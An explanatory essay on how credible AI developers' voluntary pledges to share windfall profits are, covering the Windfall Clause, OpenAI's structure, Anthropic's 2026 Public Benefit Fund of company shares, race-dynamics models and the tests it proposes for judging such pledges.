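# Credibility of AI developers' voluntary pledges to share windfall profits

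## What AI companies have promised to share, and what makes a promise credible

Several AI companies and some of their founders have promised to share very large profits from the technology with the public. The first promise came in 2019, when OpenAI capped what its investors could earn. Since then, companies and researchers have proposed contracts, gifts of shares and publicly owned funds.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) defines windfall profits as a company's annual profits once they reach roughly 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Gross world product is now somewhat above $100 trillion, so the threshold is above $1 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached it. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 percent of gross world product.

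An AI company that earns windfall profits will owe taxes, but by default nothing would oblige it to share the rest. The money belongs to the company, and in the end to its shareholders. The pledges are meant to create an obligation before the money arrives, and they differ a good deal in how strong an obligation they create.

### The pledges so far

- March 2019: OpenAI (2019) announces a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors can receive at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that goes to OpenAI's nonprofit.
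- January 2020: O’Keefe and colleagues, in a report that OpenAI helped to fund, propose the windfall clause, a contract in which an AI company promises in advance to give away a rising share of any windfall profits.
- 2021: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publishes the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He wants to spread wealth by taxing companies and land, as nishio's summary of the essay has it.
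- October 2025: OpenAI completes a recapitalization, a change in who owns which rights in the company. Its chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, puts the nonprofit's new shareholding at about $130 billion.
- April 2026: OpenAI proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay citizens a share of the growth AI brings, Fortune (2026) reports.
- June 2026: Anthropic's seven co-founders have by now pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic makes the AI model Claude.
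- July 2026: Altman reportedly proposes giving 5 percent of OpenAI's shares to a US sovereign wealth fund. The talks are preliminary, according to AInauten's *OpenAI proposed donating 5% of its equity* (2026).
- 18 October 2026: With Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval.

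A day after Anthropic's announcement, SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk pledged to donate some of his company's shares (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

The money for these entries would come from different people. The profit cap and Anthropic's share commitment come at the expense of the company's investors. The co-founders' 80 percent comes from seven personal fortunes and leaves other shareholders' claims unchanged. Altman's essay and OpenAI's April proposal call for public policy that would apply across the industry. Supporting a law costs a company nothing until legislators pass it, and the company breaks no promise if they never do. If the law did pass, though, it would also bind rivals that had pledged nothing.

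Altman's reported offer of shares would be voluntary, but according to Fortune, the government would probably need authorization from Congress to hold shares in private companies, unless it routed them through an affiliated body. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take 50 percent without the companies' consent.

### Revenue, profit, shares and control

A promise to share windfall profits pays nothing until the profits exist, whereas a gift of shares can be worth billions of dollars long before then, though it can also lose that value. A share's value depends mostly on the profits that buyers expect later. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, before its shares traded on a stock exchange. Its revenue, the money that customers pay, was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier.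 But a company with enormous revenue can still have no profit, which is what remains after costs.

Shareholders normally elect the directors, who oversee the company and appoint its managers. They also hold the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after everyone with a fixed or capped claim has been paid. A company can separate voting power from the claim on profit, and Anthropic has largely done so. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before it sold shares to the public, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors. A company that the co-founders organized holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Neither the trust's shares nor that single share carries any claim on profit. The ordinary shares on sale to the public carry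 a claim on profit and one vote each.

A nonprofit can also be an owner. It has no shareholders and must use what it receives for its stated purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company and owns part of it. It held the residual claim under the 2019 arrangement but now holds conventional shares, which gain value in proportion with other shareholders', according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

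Both companies are public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company work for its shareholders, while those of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors' duty to balance these interests governs how they make decisions, but it doesn't set an amount that anyone must receive.

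Anthropic's new fund takes another form, a limited liability company (LLC), which its owner can run more or less as it likes. Anthropic owns all of it, so for now the giver and the receiver belong to the same group. Anthropic says it chose an LLC because it can switch between different forms of giving. Pollard and Grantham-Philips write that, unlike a private foundation, an LLC need not pay out at least 5 percent of its endowment, and it has to disclose less. It can also pay individuals in ways that a charity could not, which matters if the aim is to support people who have lost their jobs. Anthropic gets no immediate tax advantage, since it can claim a deduction only once the shares move on to a public charity.

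### Why promises about distant gains are hard to trust

Economists call a promise a credible commitment when others have reason to expect the promisor to keep it even when breaking it would benefit them. Promises about distant and unlikely gains are especially hard to make credible, because the promisor gives up little until the promise falls due and then owes a great deal.

*The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), shows how much more a promise can cost when payment is due than when the company signs it. In its example, a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion under the paper's scheme. If the company earns 10 percent a year on its money, it could cover that payment by setting aside $9.8 billion in 2019. Since there is only a 1 percent chance that it will owe the money, the expected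 cost of promising that one payment is $98 million at signing. If the company does earn the $5 trillion, the promise costs it $488 billion in 2060, about 5,000 times as much.

O'Keefe and colleagues assume that the payment recurs every year for ever, and arrive at an expected cost of $649 million at signing, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave in that year. (At exactly 10 percent the total comes out nearer to $1 billion, which makes no difference to the argument.)

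Suppose breaking its promise would cost a company $50 billion through lawsuits, lost customers and staff resignations. If it cared only about its own gain, it would pay a promised $1 billion but not a promised $488 billion. The amount owed grows with the windfall, but the penalty might not. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that with "trillions of dollars on the line" companies would have strong incentives to avoid paying. The penalty could even shrink, since a company that rich might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

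Timing is also a problem. O'Keefe and colleagues list public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments will tax or seize a company's assets among the reasons to sign. These benefits start at signing, well before any payment. O'Keefe and colleagues count this in the proposal's favor, and it does make signing attractive. But when payment comes due, the company will already have had decades of these benefits, and it keeps them even if it refuses to pay.

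They also describe a signature as a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions, yet they argue that company law permits directors to sign because the expected cost is so low. I think both can be true only if the terms are hard to escape. Outsiders can infer little about a company's intentions from a promise with a low expected cost, so its credibility has to come from the contract. Waiting until the promise is expensive would not solve this because, as they point out, a company becomes less likely to sign once it has a clear prospect of windfall profits.

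Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reach a more hopeful result in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their mathematical model, companies race to build an AI that transforms society, and each can go faster by spending less on safety. The more the winner takes, the harder it is to be careful. If all the companies have promised to give away part of the prize, each has less to lose by falling behind and can be more careful. The promise therefore serves the companies' own interests. Even when the companies in the model can find out who is ahead, they rarely want to withdraw.

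That covers the period before any company has won. The model assumes that the winner then pays, but its own terms show why a winner might not. The company has pledged a share *t* of the prize to good causes, and it values each unit given away less than a unit kept, by an amount *d* between 0 and 1. If the whole prize is worth 1 to the company, it ends up with 1 − *td* by paying and 1 by refusing. With half the prize pledged and *d* at 0.4, refusing is worth a fifth of the whole prize. Bova and colleagues name the honoring of commitments as the largest concern. They reply that companies with so much to gain from a shared promise have a powerful incentive to find ways of binding themselves. That may be true, but the incentive is strongest before the race is over, so they would have to bind themselves then.

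This arithmetic leaves out conscience, and the people who run these companies may want to give the money away. O'Keefe and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people who commit in advance give more, though they caution that the findings may not carry over to firms. Executives also leave, and a promise that has to hold for decades will probably outlast the tenure of the people who made it.

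### Five tests for a pledge

The same five questions apply to every pledge, whichever company or founder made it.

1. Is the amount fixed? Anthropic's 5 percent is a definite share of the company, though its value in dollars will move. The further 2 percent that Anthropic may add each time the company's value rises by half is at the board's discretion. Musk's "some shares" fixes nothing.
2. What triggers the payment? It may be a level of profit, a return to investors above a cap, a rise in the share price or a vote. A trigger that outsiders can check leaves less room for dispute. One that lies very far off may never matter.
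3. Who can change the terms? In 2019 OpenAI declared itself committed "legally and personally" to its mission, and in the same passage reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". The mission was firm, then, and the profit cap was part of the implementation.
4. Who can sue? Courts hear a complaint only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it. The windfall clause would be a contract with a separate body that distributes the money, so there would be another party to complain. A public announcement doesn't by itself create one.
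5. Who chooses the recipients? If the donor decides whether, when, how much and to whom, this is discretionary giving, however large the sum. Anthropic has written that its fund "might explore" large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups. In October 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had settled who would determine the beneficiaries, Pollard and Grantham-Philips found.

The third and fourth questions matter most for credibility because they concern whether anyone outside the company has power over the promise. A promise with a precise amount and a clear trigger is still weak if the company can rewrite both and nobody can challenge the change in court. The fifth question is only partly about credibility, since a company might pay every dollar on time and still leave the public with no say over where the money went.

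### Whether a kept pledge would be enough

The objection that a company will never pay is separate from the objection that it has offered too little, although people who make them often sound as if they agree. Contracts, court rulings and the record of earlier promises help in judging whether a company will pay. Whether it has offered enough depends on how much income people lose to AI, how many of them need help and what governments provide anyway.

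The $488 billion from the example above would be by far the largest yearly gift in history. Spread evenly over ten billion people, it comes to about $49 each. That would not replace anyone's wage in a rich country, though the same money would go much further if spent only on the poorest people. So a company could keep its word and still leave most of the loss uncovered. A bigger pledge would reduce the shortfall, but the company would also save more by breaking it, so enforcement would need to be stronger.

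## The case for binding companies before the profits arrive

The windfall clause began as a short passage in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that anyone who develops machines far more capable than people should do so for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that a company could do this and still make money by capping its ordinary profits at, say, a trillion dollars a year. Shareholders would keep profits up to the cap, and all of humanity would share the rest equally. Bostrom thought the promise would cost almost nothing because hardly any company would ever earn that much. But he called the guarantee valuable only "insofar as the commitments could be trusted".

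Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did little with it, because they were unsure whether company law allowed directors to sign such an agreement. Cullen O'Keefe looked into the law as an intern there in 2018 and concluded that it did, as he explains in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020). The 2020 report he wrote with Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe turned Bostrom's ceiling into a contract between the AI company and a "distributor", the body that would spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues present this as a first attempt and write that they are "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted".

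### Why sign before anyone has won

O'Keefe and colleagues want the clause in force before any single company has a serious prospect of a windfall, partly because signing costs less then. In the podcast interview, O'Keefe also compares the situation to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. He suggests that people who did not know whether they would be born in a country that industrialized early or late would have shared the gains of the industrial revolution more evenly. AI companies were in something like that position in 2020. By 2026 a few had pulled well ahead, so companies had a better idea of which of them might earn a windfall.

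Sharing the windfall will also be harder to debate calmly once it arrives. By then, some people will be much richer and others resentful, and the winning company will have the means to lobby against any tax.

The legal case for signing also depends on timing. Delaware, the legal home of many major American companies, lets directors give company money away if the gift serves the company and is reasonable in size. Its courts use as a guide the federal cap on a company's tax deduction for gifts, which is 10 percent of taxable income. A windfall payment could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge stock options. Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options in 2005, when it had been valued at only $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for $5.3 billion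 before tax. The grant was probably reasonable when Facebook made it, even though $5.3 billion would be absurd pay for running a small startup.

The same reasoning works against directors who wait. If a windfall is already likely, the expected cost is large on the day of signing, and the comparison with stock options no longer helps them. (Whether a court could later force the company to pay is a separate problem.)

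O'Keefe and colleagues offer some evidence that signing could help a company recruit. They cite a study that found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one. The study compares whole companies with very different reputations, so it is weak evidence of how much an AI company would save by signing one contract.

The argument about governments has an odd precedent in the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, the company offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

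AI companies now face similar political pressure. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation* that President Trump hinted in July 2026 that they might make a public "contribution", though he gave few details. Senator Sanders's bill would take half their shares. In 2020, a windfall clause might have headed off such demands. It would be less useful against a government that wants a large sum soon, because a signatory owes less than 1 percent of its profit until that profit passes 1 percent of gross world product.

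### What a signatory would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues give an illustrative schedule with four brackets. The dollar amounts below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly its current level.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars | Rate owed on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
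| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The rates are marginal, as in most income taxes, so each one applies only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. A company whose profit is 2 percent of gross world product, or $2.4 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 percent ($10.8 billion) on the next $1.08 trillion, and 20 percent ($240 billion) on the remaining $1.2 trillion. The total would be $250.8 billion, or about 10.5 percent of its profit.

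The average rate stays well below the marginal one. A company whose profit is at the windfall threshold of 1 percent of gross world product owes 0.9 percent of that profit, roughly the share a typical large American company already gives to charity. A company whose profit equals 5 percent of gross world product owes about 16 percent of it, and at 10 percent the company owes about 18 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any company reaching the top bracket.

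Under Bostrom's ceiling, a company gives up every dollar above a set level, so it has no reason to earn more and good reason to hide what it does earn. This schedule avoids that problem because the company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, and the total it owes never jumps.

The 1 percent bracket will never raise much money, but a company that has made small payments for years would find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound. The payments would also give the distributor some practice before the sums became enormous.

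### The trigger on 2026 profits

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm in the world with profits above the first bracket. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, has now joined it. Its net income was $65.3 billion in a single quarter, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Over a full year that would be $261 billion, roughly 0.2 percent of gross world product. (The schedule counts profit before income tax, so the relevant figure is somewhat higher.)

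Nvidia has not signed a windfall pledge. If it had, it would owe about $1.4 billion a year, or half a percent of its profit. Its revenue doubled in the past year, but its annual profit is still more than $900 billion below the windfall threshold. If its profits doubled every year, a rate few companies of any size have sustained, it would cross the threshold in a little over two years.

Anthropic and OpenAI are much further away. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is $68 billion. Even if all of that were profit, Anthropic would still be in the first bracket and owe nothing. OpenAI would also owe nothing on any yearly profit up to $120 billion.

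O'Keefe and colleagues intended the windfall clause for companies that build or use very powerful AI. Nvidia mostly sells chips to those companies, so a clause signed only by AI developers would miss its profits.

The trigger also depends on how profits are divided among companies. Suppose five companies each earn 0.9 percent of gross world product, for a total of $5.4 trillion. None has reached a windfall, and together they would owe $48 billion. A single company with the same $5.4 trillion would owe $851 billion, nearly eighteen times as much. The loss of work and wages might be the same in both cases.

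Reported profit can also stay low for years while a company spends its revenue on research and computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using the company's market value as the trigger instead, since managers cannot lower it without upsetting shareholders. Under such a rule, the leading AI companies would probably owe something much sooner, but they might not yet have any profit to pay it with.

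### Could a promise to share make the race safer?

As Bova and colleagues found, a shared promise could also make companies more careful while they compete, before any money changes hands.

Their model builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. A disaster leaves every company with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much companies mind a rival's victory. At *e* = 0 they don't mind at all, and at *e* = 1 they mind it as much as a disaster.

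Suppose there are two companies, the leader's capability is 0.2 higher, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other company can overtake it only by choosing safety just below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − 0.2 to that company, while losing is worth 0.5*s*, so it does better by overtaking whenever *s* is above 0.4. The leader therefore can't stay ahead with safety above 0.4, and at that level the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

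Now suppose both companies promise half the prize to good causes and value each dollar given away at 60 cents, so *d*, their loss per dollar given, is 0.4. Winning is now worth 0.8 and losing 0.55, a much smaller gap. The leader can raise its safety to 0.64 before the other company has any reason to overtake it, and the chance of disaster drops to 36 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.51 despite the promise to give away half the prize, because the leader is much more likely to have a prize. If both companies promise about 71 percent, the leader can choose complete safety, and its expected payoff is 0.71.

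In the model the clause takes effect only if every company signs, so no company can refuse to sign and still benefit from the safety that the others' pledges bring. Each company compares everyone signing with no one signing, and Bova and colleagues find that companies often prefer everyone signing. They describe the case with two companies, *e* at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2 as neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. In that case, both companies gain from pledging the whole prize as long as *d* is no more than about 0.4. More competitors, closer capabilities and greater hostility between companies each raise that limit, because they make the race more dangerous and so give every company more to gain from calming it.

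The result depends heavily on *d*, which is 1 for a company that cares only about its own money. For such companies, the clause shrinks the winner's and the losers' payoffs in the same proportion, so they race as recklessly as before and signing only loses them money. In the model, the clause therefore helps most with companies that already care a fair amount about where the money would go.

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner will pay, but they test whether companies would want to leave once they learn who is ahead. They conclude that a leader might want to weaken a strong clause but would still prefer it to no clause.

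Their formulas support that only in part. A leader that is far enough ahead can choose complete safety without any clause, so a clause leaves it worse off. With two companies, this applies to any lead of 0.5 or more, which occurs 56 percent of the time when capabilities are random. If both companies have pledged the whole prize and *d* is 0.4, the leader would prefer no clause in 72 percent of races. With ten companies, that figure falls to 20 percent because the leads are smaller. The promise is most secure in a close race and weakest when one company is clearly ahead, which is also when a windfall is most likely.

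*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 essay by a writer known as Larks, disputes the safety claim itself. Larks expects that a company's managers would in practice decide where the money goes. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns a tenth of the company can spend a tenth of the profits. If the company gives away half its profits, the executive has only a twentieth to spend but also directs the half that goes to good causes. An executive with strong political views might well prefer that, and would find the prospect of a rival having it alarming. Bova and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the winner and losers value the donations equally.

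Larks proposes that all companies name the same recipients in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues outline trusts outside the company's control, which would address much of the objection, but Larks replied that he knew of no company that had set one up.

### Would investors avoid a company that signed?

Investors choosing between two similar AI companies would presumably prefer the one that had not pledged to share its windfall profits. If so, the more public-spirited companies would raise less money and be less likely to outcompete the others. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They suggest a company could pay its pledge in shares instead of cash, and sell new investors shares whose claim on windfall profits ranks ahead of the distributor's.

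A former equity analyst criticized this in an online discussion of the proposal, *FHI Report*. The analyst argued that paying in shares changes little, since a company can sell shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. Ranking ahead of the distributor matters mainly in a bankruptcy, when the company would owe the distributor nothing anyway. Exempting all new shares from the clause would protect new investors but greatly weaken the promise, because a startup that signed in its first year and then sold shares round after round might end up with the clause covering about 1 percent of the company. O'Keefe replied that later advice favored issuing a special class of very low-ranking shares at signing, while they are worth little, and holding them in trust.

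Under any of these devices, investors still give up whatever money reaches the public, but that may not deter them much. In the 2 percent example, they would lose about a tenth of the company's pre-tax profit, and only after they had already become enormously rich. OpenAI raised money under a much tighter limit on returns, though it later dropped the limit.

A broader worry in the same discussion was that the clause would discourage useful investment. A project that returns 20 percent a year would return only 5 percent after a 25 percent tax and a 50 percent windfall payment. But the 50 percent rate starts at $12 trillion of profit, and at the 20 percent rate the project would return 11 percent. O'Keefe conceded that some innovation would be lost but thought the benefits probably outweighed the loss.

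### What if competition keeps profits low?

There may never be a windfall to share. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got most of the rest. If AI followed that pattern, a company would have to create about $55 trillion of value a year, nearly half of today's gross world product, to earn the $1.2 trillion that counts as a windfall.

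O'Keefe and colleagues give reasons why AI might be different. Developing it takes a lot of data and computing power, serving one more customer is cheap, and a system that learns in one field can apply what it learned in others. All of this favors a few very large companies. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim to know that this will happen, and they intend the clause to apply only if it does.

If competition passes the gains to customers, a windfall clause is less necessary, but some people may still need help. A translator who loses her job to cheap AI gets the same low prices as everyone else, but those won't replace her salary. The clause would give her nothing, because its payments depend on a company's profits, regardless of how many people have lost work.

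### Why not pass a law instead?

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax has more democratic legitimacy and that governments have stronger means of collecting it. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. They argue for a contract partly because they think nobody could get such a tax passed, and partly because a national tax would mostly benefit the citizens of the few countries where AI companies are based, while a distributor could spend the money anywhere. *Democratising AI* (2023) also treats the clause as a middle way in case taxes fall short.

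In the online discussion, O'Keefe added that campaigners would need to persuade only a handful of companies, and that company policy is more flexible than law and easier to make permanent. The last two advantages seem to conflict, because a company that can easily change its policy can also reduce what it has promised to share.

The clause might also reduce tax revenue. The contract could not stop a government from taxing the windfall, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to make heavy taxes less likely. If a $250 billion payment prevented a tax that would have raised $400 billion, the public as a whole would be worse off, though people in poor countries might still gain.

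### Who has signed

Persuading a handful of companies has proved difficult. In May 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), on whether one would do so by 2025. It resolved "No" in February 2025, by which time forecasters had put the chance at 1 percent. No company is known to have signed one since.

For a time the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, worked on the body that would receive the money under such a contract. *The Windfall Trust*, by the institute, describes a fund in which everyone on earth would hold a share from birth. The fund would pay the poorest first and eventually provide a minimum income for all. In late 2024 the institute began turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

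The Windfall Trust began with a fund for companies' windfall profits but now spends much of its effort on public policy. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for the economic effects of AI. Its work covers job losses, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue, according to IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of its chief executive. It has also published a catalogue of policy proposals, which its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents as a response to governments' lack of a plan for large-scale job losses.

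In May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed an initial $250 million to grants, partnerships and its own work on the economic effects of AI, as Siddarth and Zaremba (2026) announced in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. That money doesn't depend on anyone earning a windfall, but it is only about a thousandth of what a signatory with profits of 2 percent of gross world product would owe in a single year.

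## The case for setting aside company shares

In October 2026, Anthropic set aside some of its own shares, a different approach from the windfall clause. A company with $50 billion in yearly profit would owe nothing under the clause, but anyone who owned 5 percent of its shares could sell them and spend the money the same year.

Setting aside shares also avoids disputes about how to measure profit. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.2 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to an accounting rule that made the company revalue notes that convert into shares, because its stock had risen so much. In the same period, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. A trigger based on reported profit would still have counted those six months as a large loss.

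A gift of shares can also remove most of the need to trust the company. Once a company has given away 5 percent of its shares, it has no later promise to break. The value of the recipient's stake grows with the company, and directors who regret the gift can't take it back. But this works only if the company transfers the shares to an outside owner, which Anthropic has not yet done.

### What Anthropic announced

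When Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026, the first 5 percent still needed stockholders' approval, and the board could choose whether to add another 2 percent for each 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. It said the fund and earlier pledges by its co-founders and employees together came to roughly 20 percent of its shares.

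Anthropic does some work for the public benefit, such as safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits. That work also helps its business, so it stays inside the company. The fund is for work that Anthropic could not easily do as a business, mainly helping people whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, but it thinks the pace of AI progress may call for "bolder approaches".

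Technology companies often promise their executives more shares as the company grows. Anthropic says it is "instead directing that equity to the public benefit", in a passage quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the company's announcement with its later filing. But an executive usually has a contract and can sue if the company withholds shares she has earned, whereas the board decides each time whether to give the fund its extra 2 percent.

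Eight days after the announcement, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must give the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said it had contributed the shares. As Token Runner points out, the S-1 doesn't mention a stockholder vote, so it is unclear whether stockholders approved the gift or Anthropic found that it didn't need their approval. The final prospectus of 19 November also treats the contribution as complete, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese news report.

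The fund received 846,840,960 Class N shares. These carry the same claim on profit as the Class A shares that the public can buy, but almost no voting rights.

### What the 5 percent is worth

Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83 each, which made the fund's holding worth $70.3 billion. The price rose 17 percent on the first day of trading, leaving the company worth about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Five percent of that is $87.5 billion.

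The fund's actual shares were worth a little less that day, about $82 billion. Anthropic had calculated the 5 percent from the number of shares on 30 June, and it has since sold more than a billion new ones. The fund therefore owns slightly less than 5 percent of the company, which now has more cash from the sale.

The value of the fund's shares can change quickly. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) put it at about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) reported that by 4 December the share price was about 45 percent above the offer price. The same shares were then worth about $102 billion. A fall in the price would shrink the fund just as fast, and AI companies might lose value at the same time as the people the fund is meant to help lose income.

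Turning the shares into cash would also take time. The fund holds about three-quarters as many shares as Anthropic sold in its public offering, the largest on record, so a quick sale would probably push the price down. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that donations might come from selling shares or, later, from cash dividends. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that investors should expect no dividends, in which case the fund would have to sell shares or give them away.

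A permanent 5 percent stake in AI companies would be better for the public than a windfall clause if the companies become merely very profitable, but the clause would be better if one of them comes to dominate the world economy. Ignoring taxes, the owner of 5 percent of a company has a claim on 5 percent of its profit at any level of profit. A company that had signed the clause would owe less than 5 percent of its profit until that profit reached about 1.3 percent of gross world product, or $1.5 trillion a year, and more than 5 percent above that point.

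### How the stake could grow

The October announcement left it unclear how Anthropic would count the 50 percent steps. Suppose the company triples in value. If each step equals half of the original baseline, the company passes four steps, at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the baseline, and the board can add 8 percentage points. If each step is 50 percent above the previous one, it passes only two, at 1.5 and 2.25 times the baseline, which allows the board to add 4 points.

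The S-1 settled the matter in favor of the second method, with the offer price as the baseline. It also measured the company's share price instead of its total value, which is stricter because a company can raise its total value by selling new shares, even if investors won't pay more for each one.

| Milestone | Share price | Multiple of offer price | Fund's stake if the board adds the full 2% each time |
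|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | 1 | 5% |
| First | $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Second | $186.75 | 2.25 | 9% |
| Third | $280.13 | 3.375 | 11% |

If the share price tripled, it would reach $249, between the second and third milestones, and the fund would hold at most about 9 percent (nearer 8.7 percent, because each new batch of shares also enlarges the total). The choice of method matters even more if Anthropic grows a lot. A tenfold rise would allow 10 extra percentage points under the rule Anthropic adopted, but 36 under the more generous reading.

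The board can make a contribution under this rule only if the shares have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and their average closing price over the ten days before the contribution is also above it. In early December 2026 the shares were only a few dollars short of the first milestone. Even if they crossed it immediately and stayed above it, the board could not add anything under this rule before the spring of 2027.

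At the first milestone, Anthropic would be worth roughly $2.25 trillion, and the extra 2 percent would be worth $45 billion. Other shareholders would bear the cost, since the new shares would dilute their stakes. But the company would have gained about $750 billion in value since the offering, so the contribution would take only about 6 percent of that gain. The board could easily defend making the contribution, but it could also keep the $45 billion for shareholders by doing nothing.

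### Who owns the shares now

The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic that holds Anthropic shares, so in accounting terms the group holds a claim on itself. According to the S-1, as quoted by Token Runner, the shares are "legally outstanding" but don't count as outstanding in Anthropic's accounts while the subsidiary holds them.

If the fund sold some of the shares, the cash would belong to the subsidiary and so stay within Anthropic's group. An LLC that closes normally passes its remaining assets to its owner. Anthropic could write rules that prevent the money from returning to it, but it has not yet published the fund's rules.

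Once the fund gives shares to an outside charity, Anthropic can no longer recover them. The shares generally turn into Class A shares, so the charity gets one vote per share and can sell them on the stock exchange. They also begin to count as outstanding in the accounts, which reduces the profit attributed to each existing share. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's shares already belong to a separate nonprofit.

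Anthropic has not yet made a gift, but it has taken a real step by creating the shares, telling investors about them before they bought, and putting them where its board can give them away. Ritter observed that it helps investors to "know what they're buying". A shareholder who bought at $83 will find it hard to complain later if the company gives away 5 percent.

### Why an LLC, and the doubts about it

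A private foundation would have constrained Anthropic more. The donor can't take a foundation's money back for its own use, and under the 5 percent payout rule a foundation with $70 billion would have to spend about $3.5 billion a year.

Katherina Rosqueta, who directs the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC has "a lot more flexibility and latitude", which is also Anthropic's reason for choosing one. That flexibility could matter a good deal in responding to job losses, because nobody knows which workers will lose income to AI, how quickly, or whether governments will act first. The best response might be cash payments, a grant to an existing charity or an investment in a company that retrains people, and an LLC can make all three. Tax law also limits how much of a single business a private foundation can keep, which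 would be awkward for a fund meant to hold Anthropic shares as they grow in value.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, accepts that an LLC can do more but says that a company that spends outside traditional charity enters a "gray area" where it is harder to tell how the public benefits. He also called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act. Six days after Pollard and Grantham-Philips published his remarks, Anthropic's S-1 showed that the company had moved the shares into the fund. The transfer partly answers him, but the giving has not happened yet.

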